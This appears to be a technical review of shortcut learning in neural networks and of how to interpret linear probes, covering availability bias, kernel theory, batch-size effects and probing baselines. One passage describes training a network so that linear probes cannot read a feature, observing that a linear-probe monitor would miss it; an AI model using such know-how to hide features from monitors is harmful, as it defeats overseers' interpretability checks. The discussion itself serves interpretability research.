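In the main experiments, Hermann and colleagues kept the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and varied the shortcut's predictivity and scale. They trained an eight-layer ReLU network, 128 units wide, on 3,200 examples and averaged the results over ten runs. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the one with the larger scale. When the shortcut was scaled up enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. The pattern was the same when $\sigma_{sc}$ was changed to 0.4 or 0.8.

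The bias also depends on the architecture. When the shortcut had 64 times the core feature's scale and a predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias. When the two features were equally predictive and the shortcut had 32 times the core's scale, networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than a linear network with the same initial weights and data. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias, while linear networks were relatively unbiased. If scaling had simply left the core feature too faint to learn from 3,200 examples, the linear networks should have been about as biased as the others.

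Nesting had a similar effect to scale. When the two features had the same scale, networks preferred the one behind fewer layers. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's earlier finding that networks can favour an easy feature over a more predictive but harder one.

### Object size and image backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues then turned the two hidden numbers into pictures containing a circle and a square. The circle's colour encoded the shortcut, the square's colour encoded the core feature, and the circle's area set the shortcut's availability. They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on these pictures. When the two features were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's relative size. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the bias persisted even if the circle was less predictive. This could partly explain why image classifiers so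 often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of the picture than the object does.

They found the same kind of excess reliance in more natural images. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The bird matched the label in 99% of the training images, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18 became more accurate on images where bird and background agreed and less accurate where they conflicted. Both changes were much larger than they would be for an optimal classifier. Smiling had a similar effect on classifying faces as "attractive" in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, but the core feature is less clear there because attractiveness is a matter of opinion.

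By itself, this only shows that predictivity doesn't explain everything, and "availability" would just be a name for whatever it leaves unexplained. Stronger evidence comes from editing the images. Networks trained on larger birds, on backgrounds with missing patches or on grey backgrounds were more accurate on images where bird and background conflicted. Blurring the backgrounds or adding noise to them also made networks rely more on the bird.

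Some of these effects also appeared in a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, even though the researchers froze it and trained only its final linear layer. The preference there presumably comes from how strongly the frozen representation encodes the background. The probes on Qwen3-1.7B also followed whichever feature changed the activations more.

### The neural tangent kernel

Hermann and colleagues explain the difference between linear and nonlinear networks with the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The kernel measures how much training on one input changes the output for another. For a network $f$ with weights $\theta$, it is the product of two gradients:

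$$k(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

When a training step raises the output for $x$, it also raises the output for $x'$ if the kernel $k(x, x')$ is large, and leaves it about the same if the kernel is zero. In an extremely wide network, each weight moves so little during training that the kernel stays practically constant, so a formula can give the result of training.

The formula splits what the network learns into independent patterns, called eigenfunctions. Each pattern assigns a number to every input, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ sets how fast the network learns it. With squared-error loss, the error along pattern $i$ after time $t$ is proportional to $e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$. If two patterns have eigenvalues of 10 and 1, the error on the first falls to 1% of its starting value in the time the error on the second takes to fall to 63%.

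### Why ReLU networks are biased and linear ones are not

The theorems concern two-layer networks and two features with scales $a_1$ and $a_2$. Hermann and colleagues measure how much rescaling a feature slightly changes the network's predictions. They use the alignment between the old and new predictions, which equals 1 if the two are the same up to a constant factor. The network's sensitivity to feature $i$, written $\zeta_i$, is the derivative of this alignment with respect to the feature's scale. If the first derivatives don't distinguish the two features, they compare the second derivatives, and so on.

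In a linear network, the alignment stays at exactly 1 under any small rescaling. Every derivative is zero for both features, so the network has no availability bias. In a ReLU network, the two features have the same sensitivity up to the eighth derivative. At the ninth, they differ. If $q_i$ stands for the product of a feature's scale $a_i$ and its $\mu_i$, the difference is

$$|\zeta_1| - |\zeta_2| = 5670\,\frac{q_1^8\, q_2^8}{(q_1^2 + q_2^2)^9}\,(q_1^2 - q_2^2)$$

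Only the last factor can be negative. The direction of the bias is therefore

$$\text{sign}\big((q_1^2 - q_2^2)(a_1 - a_2)\big)$$

where +1 means a bias towards the more available feature and −1 a bias towards the less available one. If the features are equally predictive, the answer is always +1. In general, the network favours the feature with the larger product $q = a\mu$, so a large enough scale can make up for lower predictivity.

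If the core has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85, their values of $\mu$ are about 1.28 and 1.04. The shortcut has the larger product of scale and $\mu$ once its scale is more than 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24, times the core's. Taking the core's scale as 1, a shortcut with a scale of 1.2 has a product of 1.24, and the network still favours the core. At a scale of 1.3, the shortcut's product is 1.35 and the network favours the shortcut.

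This result depends on three approximations: an infinitely wide network, a quadratic function in place of the true ReLU kernel, and a spread of examples within each class that shrinks towards zero. Hermann and colleagues checked the last two by fitting models with the true kernel to 50 examples, and the predicted pattern held. However, those examples had a standard deviation of only 0.01, so this is a better test of the quadratic function than of the small spread.

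The small spread seems the most doubtful of the three. If the examples in each class cluster tightly around their mean, both features predict the label almost perfectly, but a predictivity of 0.85 or 0.9 requires the classes to overlap considerably. The figure of 1.24 combines the two cases, so it is only a rough guide.

The theorem also gives only the direction of the bias, and the bias is tiny within this theory. For two features with equal predictivity and equal scale, the definitions imply that doubling one of the scales lowers the alignment from 1 to about 0.9999998. The trained networks had far larger biases than this. So the theory correctly predicts which networks are biased and in which direction, but something else, perhaps depth or the movement of the weights during training, probably accounts for most of the effect.

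### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Earlier explanations don't separate availability from predictivity. One is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to use the simplest feature that predicts the labels. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) tested it on images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph, where either half is enough to predict the label. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole et al., 2022) repeated the task with 50,000 images and found that the network relied on the digit.

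Simplicity bias explains the nesting results well, since extracting a deeply nested feature takes a more complicated function. It also fits the evidence from Scimeca and colleagues that simple solutions take up more of the weight space. But it doesn't obviously explain amplification, because a circle's colour is no simpler to compute when the circle is four times the size. If we call a larger feature simpler on the grounds that it needs smaller weights, then "simple" means much the same as "available".

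Gradient starvation, which Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) describe in *Gradient Starvation*, concerns competition between features during training. Under the usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, an example with output $f$ and label $y$ pushes on the output with a force of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{yf}}$$

At the start of training, $f$ is near zero and the force is 0.5. Suppose the network then learns colour, which alone brings $yf$ to 4 on most examples. The force on those examples falls to about 0.018, or 28 times weaker. Shape would have been just as useful for them, but little gradient is left to learn it from. The force is still large on the examples that colour gets wrong, but there may be few of them.

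Starvation explains why a network would neglect the second feature, but not why it learned colour first. Pezeshki and colleagues explain the order by each feature's strength, but Hermann and colleagues criticise their definition of strength for mixing predictivity with availability. Hermann and colleagues also found shortcut bias in networks trained with squared error, so cross-entropy can't be essential to it.

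Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose a feedback process that could widen an early lead. They find that a trained layer's weights respond most strongly to the directions in its input that most affect the network's output:

$$W_i^\top W_i \;\propto\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} \nabla f_i(h_p)\, \nabla f_i(h_p)^\top$$

Here $W_i$ is the weight matrix of layer $i$, $h_p$ is that layer's input for example $p$, and $f_i$ is the network from that layer on. If the output comes to depend on a feature, the weights for that feature grow, and the output depends on it even more. The formula has been proved only for special cases, but across 121 classification tasks the median correlation between its two sides was above 0.85.

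The same relation can reveal a feature that nobody thought to label. A network trained to detect lipstick in CelebA images was 90.79% accurate, but the pixels around the eyes affected its output most. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered its accuracy by 3.66%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%.

### Shortcuts as the fastest-learned patterns

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) starts from the same kernel as Hermann and colleagues but finds that even linear networks can prefer shortcuts. In their setting, the shortcut is right for most training examples and wrong or missing for a minority. They show that the patterns shared by the largest groups of examples have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

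As a simple case, suppose 90% of examples lie around +1 or −1 on one axis, depending on their label, and the other 10% lie around +1 or −1 on a second axis. Let the variance within each group be $\sigma^2$. For the axis with a share $\pi$ of the examples, the eigenvalue $\lambda$ and the final weight $w$ in a linear network are

$$\lambda = \sigma^2 + \pi, \qquad w = \frac{\pi}{\sigma^2 + \pi}$$

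| Variance | Eigenvalues (majority, minority) | Final weights (majority, minority) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0, 0.2 | 0.90, 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.901, 0.101 | 0.999, 0.990 |

With a variance of 0.1, the network learns the majority's axis five times as fast as the other axis and eventually gives it nearly twice the weight. With almost no variance, it still learns the majority's axis much faster, but the two final weights are nearly equal. Lim and colleagues therefore object to the small-spread assumption in Hermann and colleagues' theorems, because it removes this difference in weight. They also trained a two-layer ReLU network on four clusters of points, and its decision boundary tilted towards the larger clusters only when the clusters were spread out.

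The two results on linear networks don't really contradict each other. The final weights in the table give the least-squares fit to the training data, which relies more on the majority's axis because the majority makes up most of the data. Hermann and colleagues ask whether a network relies on a feature more than the statistics of the data justify, and in their two-class setting a linear network does not.

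Lim and colleagues also tested the remedy that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed for gradient starvation. It adds a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2} f^2$ to the loss to keep outputs from growing too large, where $\lambda$ here sets the penalty's strength. As $\lambda$ increases, the features' relative weights approach those that squared error gives. Squared error still favours the majority's feature, so the penalty may weaken a shortcut without removing it.

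### Batch size and noise

The kernel theories treat a network's gradients as fixed and don't distinguish between training on all the examples at once and training on small batches. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that batch size can determine which feature the network learns to use. They model the training examples as players in a game. Each example follows the core or the shortcut strategy, depending on whether its gradient mainly trains the part of the network that encodes the core feature or the part that encodes the shortcut. Its payoff is the fall in its own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and examples occasionally switch strategies at random.

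The payoffs depend on how much the network has already learned of each feature and on how far the two parts interfere. If the network has learned a fair amount of the shortcut (0.4 in the model's units), very little of the core feature (0.05) and the interference is 0.5, the payoffs are:

| | Update trains the core part | Update trains the shortcut part |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 1.15 | −0.58 |
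| Shortcut strategy | 0.29 | 0.58 |

The examples would gain most if they all followed the core strategy, because less can still be gained from the shortcut. But if each update uses all the examples, the core strategy yields more than the shortcut only when over 57% of them already follow it. Li and colleagues prove that, under such conditions, full-batch training ends with every example following the shortcut strategy. With batches of one, each update follows a single strategy. The core strategy then yields 1.15 and the shortcut 0.58, so the core strategy spreads from any starting point. Li and colleagues prove the same long-run result for mini-batches in general, if the training set is large enough.

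They tested this on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label was whether the digit was 5 or higher, and the colour matched the label 90% of the time. The examples' gradients separated by colour after full-batch training and by digit category after training in batches of 128. Accuracy was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with small ones, but this is weak evidence about reliance on colour because the test images had the same link between colour and label as the training images. Better evidence is that a direct measure of shortcut bias fell as batches got smaller.

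In the same data, colour accounted for 25.4% of the variation in the raw images and digit category for 16.6%. This gap understates the difference, because nearly all of category's share can be explained by its correlation with colour. Colour and category agree 90% of the time, which gives a correlation of 0.8, so category would account for about $0.8^2 \times 25.4\% \approx 16.3\%$ even if the digits' shapes made no difference.

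Noise in the images increased the shortcut bias, whereas noise from small batches reduced it. Li and colleagues explain this with a result about large random matrices. Let $\beta$ be the strength of a feature in the data and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise. If $\beta$ is below $\sigma$, the main directions of variation in the noisy data contain practically no trace of the feature. If $\beta$ is above $\sigma$, the squared alignment between the feature's true direction and the one in the noisy data is $1 - \sigma^2/\beta^2$. With $\sigma = 1$, the squared alignment is 0.89 for a feature of strength 3, 0.31 for one of strength 1.2, and practically 0 for one of strength 0.9. Increasing noise therefore hides the weaker feature first, which in these images is the digit.

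The claim about batch size is hard to reconcile with other results. Hermann and colleagues trained their networks in batches of 64 and still found a strong shortcut bias, so ordinary training apparently doesn't reach the long-run outcome in the theorem. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons: a network can reduce its remaining loss by memorising noise instead of learning the core feature, and heavy early reliance on the shortcut may be difficult to reverse. The theorem also assumes that separate parts of the network encode the two features, and the main evidence for this assumption comes from a single small network. Small batches probably help, but by less than the theorem implies.

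### Measuring availability in real data

In generated data, availability is a number that the experimenter sets. For real images, Lim and colleagues propose to calculate it from the kernel. Let $\mathbf{g}$ list the label, +1 or −1, that a feature alone would give each example, and let $K$ be the table of kernel values for all pairs of examples. The feature's availability is

$$A = \frac{\mathbf{g}^\top K\, \mathbf{g}}{\lVert \mathbf{g} \rVert^2\, \lVert K \rVert_F}$$

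where $\lVert K \rVert_F$ measures the overall size of the table. The value is high if training on one example mostly helps with others that have the same value of the feature. It behaves sensibly in a simple test, where enlarging a patch in the corner of an image from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels raised the patch's availability.

The results for natural images are less convincing. On Waterbirds with cross-entropy, the shortcut's availability exceeded the true label's by an average of 0.015, with a spread of 0.045 over five runs, although the difference was clearer with squared error. Lim and colleagues also chose the shortcut labels by looking at which images the trained networks got wrong, which makes it less surprising that the networks had learned them. Their measure of availability also depends on predictivity, since a shortcut's availability rose when they made it match the true label more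 often. Hermann and colleagues criticise Pezeshki and colleagues' notion of strength for mixing the two in the same way.

Lim and colleagues report a case in which availability failed to predict which feature a network would rely on. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds. The background had a lower availability than the true label, yet the network's predictions on test images followed the background more closely. The network had first learned to call every bird a landbird, since most of them were, and this made labels with many landbirds appear more available. Calling every bird a landbird has a predictivity of about 78% on the training images, compared with 95% for the background. Lim and colleagues suspect that this difference led the network to rely on the background later in training.

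## What does a linear probe measure?

A linear probe measures how well a feature can be decoded from a network's activations, but its score also depends on the probe, the inputs and how common each value of the feature is, so the same score can mean different things. The name and usual form of the method come from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016).

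### Fitting a probe

The narrowed AlexNet in Hermann and Lampinen's study reduces each image to 29 numbers before its output. One could test whether those numbers encode colour as follows.

1. Freeze the network, so that nothing in the later steps changes its weights.
2. Run images through it, and record the 29 activations and the object's colour for each.
3. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the colour from the activations.
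4. Score the classifier on new images.
5. Compare the score with what a guesser could get without seeing the activations, and with the score of the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

The classifier in step 3 is

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $W$ has one row of weights for each colour, and $b$ has one constant for each colour. The softmax function turns the ten resulting sums into probabilities that add up to 1. With 29 activations and ten colours, the probe has 10 × 29 + 10 = 300 adjustable numbers. Fitting them is a convex problem, which means that there are no local minima for the fit to get stuck in.

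Alain and Bengio mostly probed for the class label. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers, and fell at almost every step in between. The training loss directly favors linearly separable classes only at the final layer, so the gradual improvement in earlier layers is a by-product.

### What an untrained network can score

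The guesser in step 5 matters because features are often unbalanced. If 90% of the objects are red, a probe that ignores the activations and always predicts "red" scores 90%.

The untrained network is a less obvious baseline and often a harder one to beat. Alain and Bengio probed a small convolutional classifier of handwritten digits before training it. The probe's error fell from 8% at the input to 2% after some of the random layers, and it fell most at the first ReLU. Each random unit computes a different nonlinear function of the pixels, and the probe can combine these functions into a better classifier than it could build from the pixels.

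*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can recover any feature that is a smooth enough function of the input from a random network, as precisely as one likes, if the network is wide enough. In the paper's simulation, the inputs encoded two hidden numbers, and a probe recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network only about 100 units wide. By that width, the trained network had no advantage.

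A near-perfect score may therefore have nothing to do with what the network learned, but it still shows that the information is present. Hermann and Lampinen's probe, for example, decoded colour information that was present in a randomly initialised AlexNet. The comparison with an untrained network matters when one wants to attribute the score to training.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the task instead of revealing something about the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this with a control task. They trained probes to predict parts of speech (45 tags, such as noun and verb) from ELMo, a language network whose activations for a word depend on the sentence around it. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for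 every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might count as a preposition everywhere. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
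| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the arbitrary one, so its extra capacity mostly went into memorising. But nonlinear probes did better on the harder task of finding which word in a sentence each word depends on. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, against 89.0% for a bilinear probe (the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words). The hidden-layer probe's selectivity was −0.7, meaning it learned arbitrary rules slightly better than real syntax.

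Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe got 96.6% of the real tags right from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from an untrained version of the network, so training raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but it raised selectivity from 20.6 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that probes on the untrained network rely on recognising the word, since most words nearly always have the same tag. Words are harder to recognise from ELMo's second layer, so a probe there must get its accuracy from something else.

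Selectivity is an imperfect measure of a probe because accuracy on the control task also depends on the representation. A probe can memorise tags word by word only if the activations identify the word. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), for example, the prompting method got 74.48% of random tags right, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other results indicated the opposite. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that memorising words is part of knowing a language, and that selectivity penalises probes for memorising them well.

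Control tasks seem most useful when they test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a language model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer if transplanted into another run. Earlier activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which keeps the link between position and label but removes any other information about the label. The paper measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). On average, the real probes scored 0.284 higher than the controls for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B.

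A control can also expose a false positive. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a nonlinear probe for object colour ranked the right answer in its top ten 82% to 88% of the time, depending on the language model. The control probes scored 88% to 99%. A probe that ignored its input and always listed the most common answers would have scored about 88%.

### Description length

A probe that needs 100 examples to find a feature and one that needs 100,000 may end up equally accurate. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, use a score that also reflects how many examples a probe needs. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, and Bob has only the activations. The score is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to know every label. If they share a probe that gives the right label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes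 $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct.

Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, and Alice has to make up for that somehow. In the version called the online code, she sends a first block of labels without any compression. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. Write $B_1, B_2, \dots, B_S$ for the blocks, $m$ for the number of labels in the first one and $K$ for the number of possible labels. The total is

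$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \, \sum_{i \in B_j} \big(-\log_2 p_j(y_i \mid h_i)\big)$$

where $p_j(y_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before $B_j$ gives to the right label for example $i$.

Here is an invented case with 1,000 examples and two labels. To keep the sums simple, we assume the probe gives the correct label the same probability for every example in a block.

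| Labels sent | Examples the probe has seen | Easy feature: probability | Bits | Hard feature: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 101–400 | 100 | 0.9 | 46 | 0.6 | 221 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.95 | 44 | 0.8 | 193 |
| **Total** | | | **190** | | **514** |

Sending the labels without compression would take 1,000 bits. The labels for both features can be compressed below that, but those for the hard feature take 2.7 times as many bits as those for the easy one. This would be true even if the two probes were equally accurate after training on all 1,000 examples.

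Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels, and weights that need less precision take fewer bits. It gave similar results to the online code. On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the online code was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of ten probe designs, but the code was shorter for the real tags with all ten. Code length also separated trained from untrained networks better than accuracy did. In another part-of-speech test, the trained network had an accuracy of 97.8% and an online code of 192 kilobits, compared with 95.7% and 294 kilobits for the untrained one.

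Codelength resembles availability, since both concern how easily a model can extract a feature. But codelength measures this for a probe that starts from finished activations, which the network had to build first. In the Qwen3-1.7B study, probes and fine-tuned models did not always follow the same features, which suggests that how easily a probe extracts a feature is an imperfect guide to how easily the network does.

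### No more information than the input

These methods all try to separate what the representation contains from what the probe contributes. Pimentel and colleagues argue that this is a mistake if the aim is to measure information. The standard measure is mutual information,

$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the feature $T$ in bits and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains once one knows the representation $R$. For ten equally common colours, $H(T) = \log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits.

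They argue that $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$, because the network computes $R$ from the input $S$ alone and processing a signal can't add information about anything. If no two inputs produce the same activations, one could in principle recover the input from the activations, so $I(T;S) \le I(T;R)$ as well, and the two are equal. A sentence's representation then contains exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would tell us only about the language.

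The assumption that no two inputs share a representation is reasonable for a language model, because two long lists of real numbers almost never coincide exactly. It is less safe for a layer of ReLU units, which outputs all zeros for any input that makes every unit's sum negative. The first inequality holds without this assumption, so no layer of an image classifier can hold more information about colour than the pixels do.

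Pimentel and colleagues also argue that one should use the best probe available, however complex, because any probe's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on the mutual information and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Their own estimates show why this is hard. They compared BERT, a language model, with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector whatever its context. For English parts of speech, BERT left 0.23 of 3.61 bits of uncertainty and fastText left 0.39. For Turkish, BERT left 0.36 bits and fastText left 0.23. The Turkish result can't reflect a true difference in information, because the paper assumes that BERT's activations identify the word, and the word determines its fastText vector. It must reflect how easily the probes could extract the information, and the paper ends by calling for a proper definition of ease of extraction.

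### Usable information

Probe error in ResNet-50 falls with depth, which could not happen if probes measured mutual information. Alain and Bengio recognise this, writing that "computational convenience matters." They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person could not interpret it quickly enough to escape.

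Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this into a definition. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of models that one is willing to use, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ given $X$ is the lowest average loss that any model in the family can reach, and the usable information is the improvement over models that don't see $X$:

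$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible model, this is ordinary mutual information. If it contains linear models that predict a number with a fixed amount of Gaussian error, this is the variance of $Y$ multiplied by $R^2$, the usual score for a linear regression. A linear probe therefore estimates the information that linear models can use.

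Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow as a network processes its input. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be +1 or −1, independently and with even odds, and let the feature be their product. A linear classifier that sees $x_1$ and $x_2$ can do no better than chance on average log loss, so it has 0 bits of usable information. If the next layer computes the product, the same kind of classifier has 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both layers. Decryption can also increase usable information without increasing mutual information, since the coded message already determines the plain one.

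This seems to be the right reply to Pimentel and colleagues. Their theorem is correct, but it concerns an observer with unlimited computing power, which the later layers of a network don't have. The drawback is that the answer now depends on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can hold a lot of information about a feature even when a given family can use very little of it.

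### Letting the data choose the probe

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, avoid fixing the probe in advance. They treat a representation and a probe as a single model and ask how probable the observed labels were under it before any fitting. With $\theta$ for the probe's weights and $P$ for its design, including which weights are likely to begin with, this probability is

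$$p(y \mid h, P) = \int p(y \mid h, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid P)\, d\theta$$

The Bayesian evidence for a probe design is the probability it gives to the observed labels, averaged over the probe's possible parameters according to their prior. The evidence is low if the probe is too simple to fit the labels, or so flexible that it spreads its probability over many labellings that never occurred. To compare representations, one picks the design with the highest evidence for each and compares those values. The method is closely related to description length, since the negative logarithm of the evidence is the length of an online code in which a Bayesian probe updates after every label.

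In Immer and colleagues' tests on 28 language tasks, random representations never beat pretrained ones, which comparing accuracy alone can't guarantee. The method seldom selected a linear probe for tasks about single words or pairs of words. It did for two tasks about whole sentences, but the evidence there was barely higher than for random representations, so those probes may have just learned to give the most common answer. Linear probes could also overfit when the penalty on large weights was too small. Even with the best probe for each representation, fastText sometimes beat BERT, for instance on verb tense.

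### The case for linear probes

This weakens the case for choosing linear probes for their simplicity, but there are better reasons to use them. They memorise less than large nonlinear probes, so a high score is harder to attribute to the probe. They also take a weighted sum of a layer's activations, which is the first step each unit in the next layer performs, so if a linear probe can read a feature, a single unit in the next layer could too.

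Lee and Kondor (2026) offer a more formal argument in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. If two networks give identical output scores on every input and compute them linearly from the last hidden layer, then under mild conditions those hidden layers can differ only by an invertible linear map, plus a constant shift if the output layer has biases. Such a difference doesn't affect behaviour, so it shouldn't change what a family of probes can find. Lee and Kondor prove that the only limited families with this property are polynomials up to some fixed degree, with linear probes being the degree-1 case.

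But this argument permits degree 2 just as well. On a task about agreement between words, a probe that could also multiply two linear readings together scored 16.8 to 20.0 AUROC points higher than a linear probe, for several sizes of the language model Pythia. In addition, the theorem about hidden layers applies only to the last hidden layer.

Sometimes a linear probe fails because the network represents the feature in different terms from the experimenter's. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes could not distinguish black pieces from white ones on a given square, but they could distinguish pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's. A piece's colour depends on both which of these players it belongs to and whose turn it is, much as the product above depends on both $x_1$ and $x_2$.

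### Two features in one direction

A linear probe can completely miss a feature that a nonlinear probe finds. A puzzle from 2026 features a small network that decides whether a short text has each of eight properties, such as mentioning a food or a country, and gets each right over 95% of the time. Linear probes on its second layer, which has 64 activations, detected seven of the properties almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.995. For the eighth, mentioning a country, the linear probe's AUC was 0.487, slightly below chance, while a small nonlinear probe's was 0.987.

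The network had put country in the same direction as food. Food depends on the sign of the activations' projection onto that direction, and country depends on its magnitude. With invented round numbers, the four combinations might look like this:

| Text mentions | Projection | Projection squared |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 9 |
| A country only | −1 | 1 |
| Food and a country | +1 | 1 |
| Food only | +3 | 9 |

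A cut at zero separates food from no food. No single cut separates the two country rows from the others, because their values lie in the middle, but a cut on the squared value does. In the real network, the squared projection onto the food direction predicted country with an AUC of 0.976. Food and country were statistically independent in the data, so a correlation between them does not explain this result.

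Someone set this network as a puzzle, so it shows only that this can happen. The same investigation also produced the effect deliberately, by training a new network with a penalty whenever a linear classifier could read country from a hidden layer. At that layer, the linear AUC was 0.52 and the nonlinear AUC was 0.97, and the network still identified countries with 94.9% accuracy. A monitor that relied on linear probes would have missed the feature.

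Some evidence suggests that linear probes usually find the feature in ordinary models, but exceptions also occur outside puzzles. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tried to decode answers from the activations of six language models on twelve tasks. The model's own linear output layer was enough in 61 of the 72 model-task combinations, and rescaling the activations first made it work in one more. Five needed a nonlinear probe, and no method worked in the remaining five. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages.

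### Why linear readouts work so often

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the transformer architecture makes linear interpretability necessary. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, pass information partly through linear maps. The output layer computes each word's score as a weighted sum of activations. Attention, which moves information between words, copies it linearly once it has computed how much weight to give each word. By their theorem, any feature "communicated" through such a map must lie in the same subspace in every context.

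The theorem assumes most of what it is meant to explain. Its definition of a communicable feature requires that a linear map can recover the feature's value in every context. It follows almost immediately that one fixed direction $w$ works in every context, because $w \cdot h$ must be the same whenever the feature's value is the same. The theorem doesn't cover features that a network reads nonlinearly, like country in the puzzle. Transformers can also read features nonlinearly, since they contain nonlinear layers and compute attention scores by multiplying activations together. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used to compute attention scores may not fit the theory.

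In their experiment, they trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. In some runs, the network was about 95% accurate, while a linear probe on the same activations was only about 20% accurate. In other runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded. So a network with a nonlinear output layer may or may not represent the answer linearly. A linear output layer guarantees a linear representation in the last layer, because it is itself a linear probe for the answer.

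The theory is therefore most convincing for the last layers of a language model, where tens of thousands of word scores all depend linearly on the same activations. Saurez and colleagues tested a related prediction, that the activations for a word like "France" point in the direction that indicates France in other sentences. Using such directions without any training, they classified descriptions of six kinds of animal with 84.2% accuracy in LLaMA3-8B and six emotions with 52.4%, where chance is about 17%. These figures are for the best of the model's many attention heads, so they somewhat overstate the method's accuracy.

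Kutluozen and colleagues' result on random networks may be the better explanation for earlier layers and for features that don't affect the output. A wide layer makes many features linearly readable whether or not the network needs them.

### What high and low scores license

Suppose a linear probe scores well on new inputs, and clearly better than a guesser that never sees the activations. One can then conclude that, for inputs like those, the layer carries information about the feature, or about something that accompanies it in the probe's data, in a form that a linear model can extract. Each stronger claim needs its own evidence:

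- To say that training made the feature readable, the score must beat that of an untrained network.
- To say that the probe reads the feature itself and not a correlate, one has to test it on inputs where the two come apart.
- To say that the network uses the feature, one has to intervene on the activations.

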